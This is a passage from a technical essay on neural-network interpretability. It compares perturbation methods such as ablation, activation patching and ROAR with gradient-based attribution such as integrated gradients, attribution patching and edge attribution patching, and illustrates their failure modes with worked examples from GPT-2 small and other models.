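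A hierarchical search starts with large groups and divides only those that seem to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, then testing smaller components and finally paths. If two of the 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small seem important, a researcher can test the 12 layers and then the 6,144 neurons in those two. This takes 6,156 passes, about a sixth of the number needed to test every MLP neuron. If she knew that exactly one neuron mattered, she could find it in 16 passes by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates, but she can seldom know this about a real network. A hierarchical search can also miss neurons that matter. If the effects of a layer's neurons cancel out, or another layer can compensate for the perturbed one, the layer looks unimportant at the first step and she never tests its neurons.

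Sampling keeps the small units but tests only some combinations. RISE, another method that Abhishek and Kamath review, runs an image classifier on many randomly masked copies of a picture. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the class score it produces, so regions that tend to be visible when the score is high stand out. This estimate has random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many samples. Sampling works well for effects that appear in many combinations, but it is much less reliable for a pair of neurons that matters only when both are missing, because a small sample of pairs will probably not include that pair.

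Exhaustive perturbation is therefore practical for layers, heads, and pairs of heads in a model of this size, and for single neurons when the prompts are few and short. It becomes impractical for pairs of neurons, and for single neurons or learned features in large models. For those searches, researchers turn to attribution patching, which also reduces the need for human supervision, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*.

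## When a perturbation gives a misleading answer

Even with enough compute to run every perturbation, a researcher still has to interpret the results. Each result correctly measures how much the metric changed under that perturbation, but it may not show what the component does in the unaltered network. For example, the replacement value may have disrupted the later layers, or other components may have compensated for the loss. Gradients avoid some of these problems but share others.

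### Inputs and activations the model has never met

Removing information from an input also makes it unlike the inputs the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with an average value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held most of the useful information, so most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar to the network.

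Hooker and colleagues used this result to design a test of attribution methods called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). An attribution method scores every pixel of every training and test image. The researcher replaces the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, trains five new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster than it does after random removal. Accuracy fell more slowly than that for plain gradients and integrated gradients, although both had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random removal.

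Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with a small artificial dataset that had 16 input features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

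The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network. If the original classifier relied on one group of pixels and a new one can learn the same thing from their neighbours, ROAR will rate the first group as unimportant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores and advises more caution in using them as a benchmark. A researcher would learn little from retraining about an internal component such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, because a copy trained without that head would learn to do the task with other heads.

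Li and Janson keep the network as it is and look for a better replacement value. They distinguish two ways in which an ablation does harm. It deletes what the component had computed about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing: the later layers treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by setting the component to the constant

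$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\bigl(M_a(X),\, M(X)\bigr),$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $X$, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $L$ is a penalty for the difference, averaged over the inputs of the task. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less harm on average than the optimal constant. The expected harm from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the harm from the best constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the current input, so any harm they do beyond that of the optimal constant is spoofing.

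That extra harm was large. On the "Mary" and "John" task, the median component's penalty under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its penalty under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Zero ablation of a typical component therefore did about nine times as much damage as removing its information required. Patching from a matched prompt with different names came much closer to optimal ablation, whose penalty was 88.9% as large. These two methods also ranked the components in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and optimal ablation. This supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch from a similar prompt where one exists.

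Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. It therefore measures how well the model could perform without the component, including any compensation by other components, so a smaller measured effect is not always more accurate.

A gradient taken on an ordinary prompt avoids the off-distribution problem because it leaves every activation at its normal value. But gradients are "inherently local", as Li and Janson put it, and can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model. A researcher who uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a zero ablation also still faces the problem of the replacement value, because setting an activation to zero is an unnatural change.

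### Later components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. This is an example of self-repair, which researchers have since found in other models and tasks.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit after resample ablation, when all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of something they use. In one example, ablating attention layer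 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, and some MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and might have made it robust to missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and seven models. They define

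$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

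Part of this repair needs no backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The logit then changes by

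$$(1.02 - 1) \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31,$$

so the rescaling alone hides 0.19 of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair of direct effects to this normalization. They calculated this figure as a share of the head's direct effect, limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and treat it more as a sign that the mechanism matters than as a measurement. The type of ablation also makes a difference. For one head in a small model, zero ablation lowered $S$ on all of the tokens where the head contributed most, while resample ablation lowered it on 91% of them.

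Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That is the head's net effect on the output and the right figure for predicting the result of deleting it, but it is misleadingly small as a measure of what the head writes into the stream.

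This kind of opposition is also common in unaltered networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream and found that each layer partly reverses the one before it in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, they rescaled the first layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, especially early in the network. They warn that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that this compensation may be a separate mechanism. The mechanisms are probably at least partly separate, because GPT-2 did not show the layer-by-layer reversal but does have backup heads.

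Self-repair interferes less with finding circuits than with measuring individual effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head still stands out even when self-repair hides much of its effect. Heads near the cut-off for importance can be wrongly included or excluded. To limit the problem, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalization factor fixed, or patching single paths.

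The backward pass also runs through the normalization and the later layers, so a gradient includes their response to a small change. But it can miss a backup head that becomes active only after the main heads are removed. This can help in finding the main heads, whose gradients stay large in the intact model, but it makes the gradient a poor guide to the effect of removing them.

### Components that interact

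Single deletions can mislead even when nothing is off-distribution and no later component adapts. Suppose two networks each have inputs $a = b = 1$, and deleting an input means setting it to zero. The first network computes $y = \min(1, a + b)$, so either input alone is enough for the full output. The second computes $y = a \times b$, so it needs both.

| | $y = \min(1, a+b)$ | $y = a \times b$ |
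|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Fall after deleting $a$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Fall after deleting $b$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single deletions | 0 | 2 |
| Fall after deleting both | 1 | 1 |

The first network behaves like the review with both "great" and "superb", where deleting either word alone made it look unimportant. In the second, deleting either input removes the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the total. Both measurements are correct, but single deletions should not be read as shares of the output here, because the effect of one input depends on whether the other is present.

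Redundant inputs have the same effect on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until the researcher has removed every copy of the information, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

Deleting both inputs together shows that they matter in the first network, but even a small model has too many pairs of neurons to test them all. Shapley values correct the sums, but they give each input 1/2 in both networks, so the scores no longer show whether the network needs one input or both.

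Gradients have the same problem. In the first network, both slopes are zero at $a = b = 1$ because $a + b$ is well above the limit of 1, where the output is flat (saturation). In the second network, each slope is 1, so multiplying each slope by its input gives 1 and 1, which again add up to 2.

### Directions that create the effect they measure

Heads and layers come with the network, but a researcher can also patch along a direction in the activations. She takes the activation $h$ on one prompt and the activation $h'$ on another, and replaces only the part that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1:

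$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as though the second prompt had supplied some piece of information even when $v$ does not carry that information in the model.

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input $x$ unchanged. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. Let $v$ point halfway between the first two units, and patch along $v$ from the input 3 into the input 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. This is the correct output for the input 3, but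 the patch didn't change the third unit. The first unit differs by 2 between the two inputs, and the patch added half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, which uses the order of two names to select which one to copy. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction that carries this order in two places: MLP layer 8, which contributes almost nothing to the task, and the residual stream just after that layer, which carries the signal. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher average logit.

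| What the patch replaces | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Perturbing the learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, although perturbing the whole layer had no effect of the intended kind. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, most of the effect disappeared. The effect survived in the residual stream. They expect such illusions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the stream.

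This interpretation is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which direction counts as "illusory" in the three-unit network depends on the choice of units. With a different set of axes for the same hidden layer, the "illusory" direction would be the working one. They consider this less plausible in a real transformer, where the new axes would have to mix different components. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers reject the dormant-pathway reading, and offers an explanation that does not depend on it.

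They start from a puzzle in published results. A learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the whole activation does, although the whole contains the direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, distributed alignment search scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

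$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx \text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest}.$$

If the effects of changing each part of a state add up to the effect of changing the whole, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one small model that judges film reviews, changing the final state along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The rest of the state would then have to move the answer back by about twice the effect of replacing the input.

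The usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a direction for a larger effect, so training favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared in the final state of 14 models. With cross-entropy, directions learned inside the network also had larger effects than whole-state patching at most of the places they tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

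Patching the whole state requires no training, so it is an easy reference for any learned direction. This comparison would have immediately exposed the problem with the MLP result of Makelov and colleagues, where patching the direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole state had an effect of −8%. But a larger effect from the direction does not by itself prove that the direction is wrong. Their direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%, and they confirmed that direction with further experiments on the mechanism.

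Estimating the patch's effect with a gradient does not avoid this problem. In the three-unit network, the slopes are $(0, 2, 1)$ and the patch changes the units by $(1, 1, 0)$, so the estimated change is 2, exactly what the patch produces. The search also uses gradients to find such a direction. Patching ordinary heads and layers is less likely to mislead in this way, because nobody has optimized them to produce a large effect.

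### Finding a fact and changing it

If a perturbation shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that the model knew. The paper located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, then restores the original outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers and measures how much of the probability returns. To edit the fact, Hase and colleagues used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a false answer chosen in advance.

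Where tracing located a fact did not predict where editing would work. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME nearly always succeeds, which weakens this comparison because it leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2%. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same set-up as tracing, with noise on the subject, but even then, ignoring the tracing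 results and editing an early-to-middle layer worked better. The experiments covered short English factual prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a normal run, while an edit succeeds wherever a change can override that information. Makelov and colleagues suggest a mechanism. They show that patching a single direction in an MLP layer is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant route in a layer that never held the fact.

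A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored at the edited layer, and a mismatch between tracing and editing results does not show that tracing was wrong. Likewise, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit establishes an effect for that ablation on the prompts tested, "not yet a unique localisation". Hase and colleagues did not test using gradients to locate facts, but a gradient estimate of the tracing effect would approximate the same quantity, so there is no reason to expect it to predict the best layer to edit more accurately than tracing does.

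## How one backward pass replaces thousands of perturbations

Gradient attribution began in the late 1980s as a way to predict the effect of deleting part of a network without deleting it. Researchers wanted smaller networks and needed to know which units and weights they could do without. Researchers now use the same calculation to score every neuron in a language model in the time it takes to run the model a few times.

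### Estimating the effect of a deletion

*Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988) defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus the error with it. A unit's outgoing weights are a poor substitute for this measure because large weights can cancel out or feed units that are already saturated, and a unit whose activity hardly varies acts like a constant. But measuring relevance directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit.

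To avoid this, they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the output of unit $i$. At 1 the unit works normally, and at 0 it is gone. The slope of the error $E$ at $\alpha_i = 1$ then gives an estimate of the relevance $\rho_i$:

$$\rho_i = E(\alpha_i = 0) - E(\alpha_i = 1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}.$$

Backpropagation computes this slope for all units together. Nobody has to close a gate, because the gates exist only in the derivation.

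In one test, a single input determined the correct answer and two others were only correlated with it. The network's weights reflected the correlations, but the estimated relevance was 0.46 for the input that mattered and close to zero for the others. Although the estimate was far below the true relevance of 5.36, it identified the right input. In another test, Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the least relevant of seven inputs and retrained the network. This left a pair of inputs sufficient for the task in all 100 runs, while random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time.

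The estimate fails if the error is already at its minimum. Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error, whose slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. One network learned a rule that covered 15 cases and an exception that covered one. Since it learned the exception last, most of the remaining error was on the exception, and the squared-error estimate ranked the exception's unit above the rule's unit (0.033 against 0.029). They therefore measured relevance with the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink. The rule's unit then scored 1.49 and the exception's unit 0.17.

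Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), dealt with the vanishing slope by using second derivatives. They wanted to delete weights from a network that read handwritten digits, and considered it "prohibitively laborious" to test each deletion. If a weight $u$ changes by $\delta u$ and the others stay the same, the error changes by approximately

$$\delta E \approx g\,\delta u + \tfrac{1}{2} h\,(\delta u)^2,$$

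where $g$ is the slope of the error and $h$ is its second derivative, or curvature. Training lowers the error until no small change to a weight can lower it further, and at such a minimum $g$ is zero for every weight. A first-order estimate would therefore rate all the weights as unimportant, including those the network cannot work without. The curvature still distinguishes them. Deleting a weight changes it by $-u$, so the predicted increase in error, which Le Cun and colleagues call the saliency, is

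$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} h u^2.$$

If the error is $(u-2)^2$ and training has reached $u = 2$, the slope is 0 and the curvature is 2, so the saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$. This matches the error at $u = 0$.

Computing the curvatures of all the weights takes about as long as computing the gradient, if interactions between weights are ignored. With this simplification, the predictions agreed well with the actual error until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 of the network's 2,578 parameters. Beyond that, the interactions were too large to ignore. By retraining the network after the deletions, they could remove about 1,500 parameters with almost no loss of performance. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives, including the interactions, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removed the wrong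 weights.

Researchers who study a trained network usually avoid the vanishing slope by differentiating a quantity other than the loss, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Training does not minimize or maximize this difference, so its first derivative is generally not zero.

### Gradients at the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied first derivatives to the pixels of an image. If a classifier were linear, the coefficient of each pixel would show how strongly it affected the score of a class. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ its score for the class is approximately

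$$S(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass gives $w$ for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values to make a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. They used these maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system's error rate was 29.9%, but it had been trained on labelled object positions, while their network had been trained only on class labels. The maps evidently contained information about where objects were, though this does not prove that they accurately showed how the network computed its scores.

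Ancona and colleagues point out that absolute values hide whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it. A slope also differs from a contribution. In their example, a model predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. One more dollar adds more in the second investment, but if $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000, the first contributes \$105,000 and the second only \$10,000. Multiplying each slope by its input gives these contributions, a method called gradient × input.

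For a non-linear network, gradient × input only estimates the effect of setting an input feature to zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the exact change in output is the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value, with the other inputs held fixed. Gradient × input uses the slope at the feature's actual value instead of the average, so it is accurate when the slope stays roughly constant.

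### Integrated gradients and its axioms

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient misses an input's effect. The network computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

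Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The score of input feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network, the researcher approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The method takes many more passes than a single gradient, but their number does not depend directly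 on the number of inputs.

They justified it with axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the example above. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

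Completeness implies sensitivity, because a feature that is the only difference between the input and the baseline has to account for the whole change in output. Completeness also lets users check whether they need more points along the path, which they do if the scores do not add up to that change.

Axioms were attractive because nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real network. Hiding the highest-scoring pixels is a doubtful test because it also makes the image unlike those the network was trained on. Comparing the scores with boxes that people draw around objects is also inconclusive, since a network can reasonably use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no test they could think of separated errors in the attribution method from odd behaviour by the network or the effects of altering the data. A mathematical proof that a method satisfies an axiom does not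 require correct scores and covers every network that meets the proof's conditions.

Two more axioms narrow the choice of method. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that always give the same outputs, whatever their internal structure. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that have interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging slopes along a path from the baseline to the input always satisfies completeness and implementation invariance. Of these paths, only the straight line always satisfies symmetry.

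This result is weaker than it may seem. Sarpong and Commey note that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, and that averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms. Shapley values average in this way and can give different answers from integrated gradients. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input throughout the path, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

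Like Shapley values, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 1/2 for both $\min(1, a+b)$ and $a \times b$ at $a = b = 1$, so it cannot show whether a network needs only one input or both. Although the axioms it satisfies exclude certain errors, integrated gradients did worse than random selection at finding pixels whose removal lowered a retrained network's accuracy in tests by Hooker and colleagues.

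Integrated gradients can still be useful. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network for screening molecules, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. This led them to a design fault that had prevented the network from properly combining information about atoms and their bonds.

### Deriving attribution patching

On its way back to the input, the backward pass also computes a slope for every internal activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses these slopes to estimate the results of activation patching.

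Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a + d$ its activation on the altered prompt. $M(a)$ is the metric as a function of that one activation, with the prompt held fixed and the later layers free to respond. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, with $d$ for the size of the change, activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a + d) - M(a).$$

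If $M$ is smooth, a Taylor series gives

$$M(a + d) = M(a) + \nabla_a M \cdot d + \text{terms in } d^2 \text{ and higher powers}.$$

Subtracting $M(a)$ and dropping the higher terms leaves the attribution-patching estimate,

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot d = \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\, d_i.$$

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, $(1, 2)$ on the original prompt and $(0, 4)$ on the altered one, and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.2. The numbers change by −1 and 2, so the estimated effect of the patch is $0.5 \times (-1) + (-0.2) \times 2 = -0.9$.

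The researcher runs a forward pass on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass from the metric to get the slopes, then multiplies and adds to get the scores. One backward pass is enough for every component because it computes how the metric, a single number, depends on everything before it, whereas a patched forward pass shows how one change affects everything after it. The method therefore saves the most computation when there are many components and one metric. Scoring ten separate metrics takes ten backward passes.

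A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. For GPT-2 small, it replaces the 36,864 passes needed to patch each neuron once, or 516,096 if the researcher tests each position of the 14-token prompt separately. The same passes also score all the heads and layers. For the larger GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt this way is 30,000 times faster than patching them. He adds that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch large groups first and then divide only the important ones.

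The estimates can also be added within a layer. An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Adding scores across layers would double-count some effects, because an early head's score already includes its influence through later heads.

Nanda recommends checking the highest scores with actual patches. A patch would soon reveal that a flagged component is unimportant, so overlooking an important one is the worse error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, likewise propose using attribution patching to narrow down the components before activation patching.

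### Scoring connections and comparing the result with ACDC

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to the connections between components. Their algorithm, edge attribution patching (EAP), finds a circuit as follows:

1. Run the model on the original and altered prompts and save the activations.
2. Run one backward pass from the metric on the original prompt.
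3. For each connection, multiply the change in what the earlier component sends by the slope of the metric at the later component's input, and add up the products.
4. Average each connection's score over many pairs of prompts and rank the connections by absolute value.
5. Keep the top $k$ connections as the circuit.

All the connections into a component share the slopes at its input, so they don't each need a separate backward pass. Ranking connections by absolute value keeps those that work against the right answer as well as those that support it.

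Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time by patching. They used three tasks for which researchers had already identified circuits by hand: the "Mary" and "John" sentences, the prompts about the years of a war, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They varied the size of the circuit each method found and plotted the share of correct connections it included against the share of incorrect ones. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. EAP had the largest area on two of the tasks, but ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence as its metric.

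This is surprising, since EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs. The reason may be that EAP scores every connection in the intact model, while ACDC deletes connections as it goes, so an early deletion affects all the later tests. The accuracy of EAP's estimates doesn't explain the result, because on the Python task they agreed only loosely with exact patches. However, the manually identified circuits are incomplete, so a small difference in area is weak evidence that either method is better.

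The difference in compute is much clearer, although Syed and colleagues report the number of passes rather than running time. EAP needs only three passes per pair of prompts, while ACDC tests each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections individually. If each connection takes one test, ACDC's compute grows with the number of connections, which is at most roughly the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues' claim that it grows exponentially with the number of components therefore seems too pessimistic.

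EAP also has a limitation that dates back to the networks of the 1980s. It cannot use the KL divergence between the patched and original models as its metric. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, before any patch, so all the slopes are zero and every connection gets the same score. ACDC avoids this problem because it patches each connection and measures the result. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, which did better than EAP alone on the Python task.

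### Signs and objectives

Patching one component gives a signed result only for that component, while attribution patching gives signs for the whole network at once. A researcher can then separate the components that seem to support "Mary" from those that seem to oppose it. In GPT-2 small, this would let her look for heads like 10.7 and 11.10, which push against the right answer, without first guessing where they are.

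Gradients also let her search for a change that has a particular effect. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each position. If she used perturbation to find the small change that raises the metric fastest, she would have to vary each number separately, which takes 768 additional runs. A single backward pass computes the direction of that change. She can then make a small change in that direction, compute a new gradient and repeat.

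Simonyan and colleagues used this procedure to generate images. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2,$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The resulting pictures combined several typical views of an object. Occlusion cannot produce such pictures, because it only tests what is already in an image.

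The same kind of search can select components. Zhang and colleagues review several methods, including learned masks, which give each component an adjustable gate much like the one Mozer and Smolensky imagined. Here, gradient descent actually adjusts the gates, all together, typically to preserve the model's behaviour while closing as many as possible. This can capture some combined effects that deleting one component at a time misses. Conmy and colleagues tested one such method, subnetwork probing, and found that, like ACDC, it recovered most of the known circuits.

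The result of an optimization depends on the objective, sometimes in ways the researcher did not intend. Simonyan and colleagues generated images by maximizing a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Maximizing the probability produced less clear images. The risk is more serious for directions inside a language model. Makelov and colleagues showed that a search for the direction with the largest effect can find one that the model does not normally use.

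## Where the gradient estimate goes wrong and how it is corrected

A gradient describes a network only at a single point, and a patch can move an activation far from that point. The simplest error comes from saturation. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the output stays at 1 once $x$ passes 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ therefore predicts that setting $x$ to 0 would have no effect, but the output would actually fall from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives the correct answer, 1.

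The estimate can also be too large. At $x = 0$ the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of raising $x$ to 2 is an increase of 2, twice the real one. Noising and denoising start from different runs, so the gradient can underestimate a component's effect in one direction and overestimate it in the other.

### Saturated attention

Attention heads saturate in the same way. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. It scores each position by how well the key matches the query, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1, and a small change to the query or key hardly alters the weight.

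Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions whose scores differ by $s$. The weight on the first is then $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. At $s = 6$, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. A patch that lowers $s$ by 8 reduces the weight to 0.119, a fall of 0.88, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.02. This error matters because heads that attend strongly to one position may be among the network's most reliable components.

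Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries with badly underestimated effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Their remedy is to replace the query or key, recompute the attention weights exactly, and use gradients only for what comes afterwards:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k},$$

where $w_k$ and $w'_k$ are the weights on position $k$ before and after the change. In the example, the estimate would use the real fall of 0.88. A naive calculation for the keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a version that grows with the square, as attention itself does. Correcting all the queries and keys then takes less computation than two forward passes.

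### Effects that cancel

A component can influence the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one of them can make the component appear unimportant. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the metric directly and causes later layers to subtract 0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates that subtraction by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the real effect.

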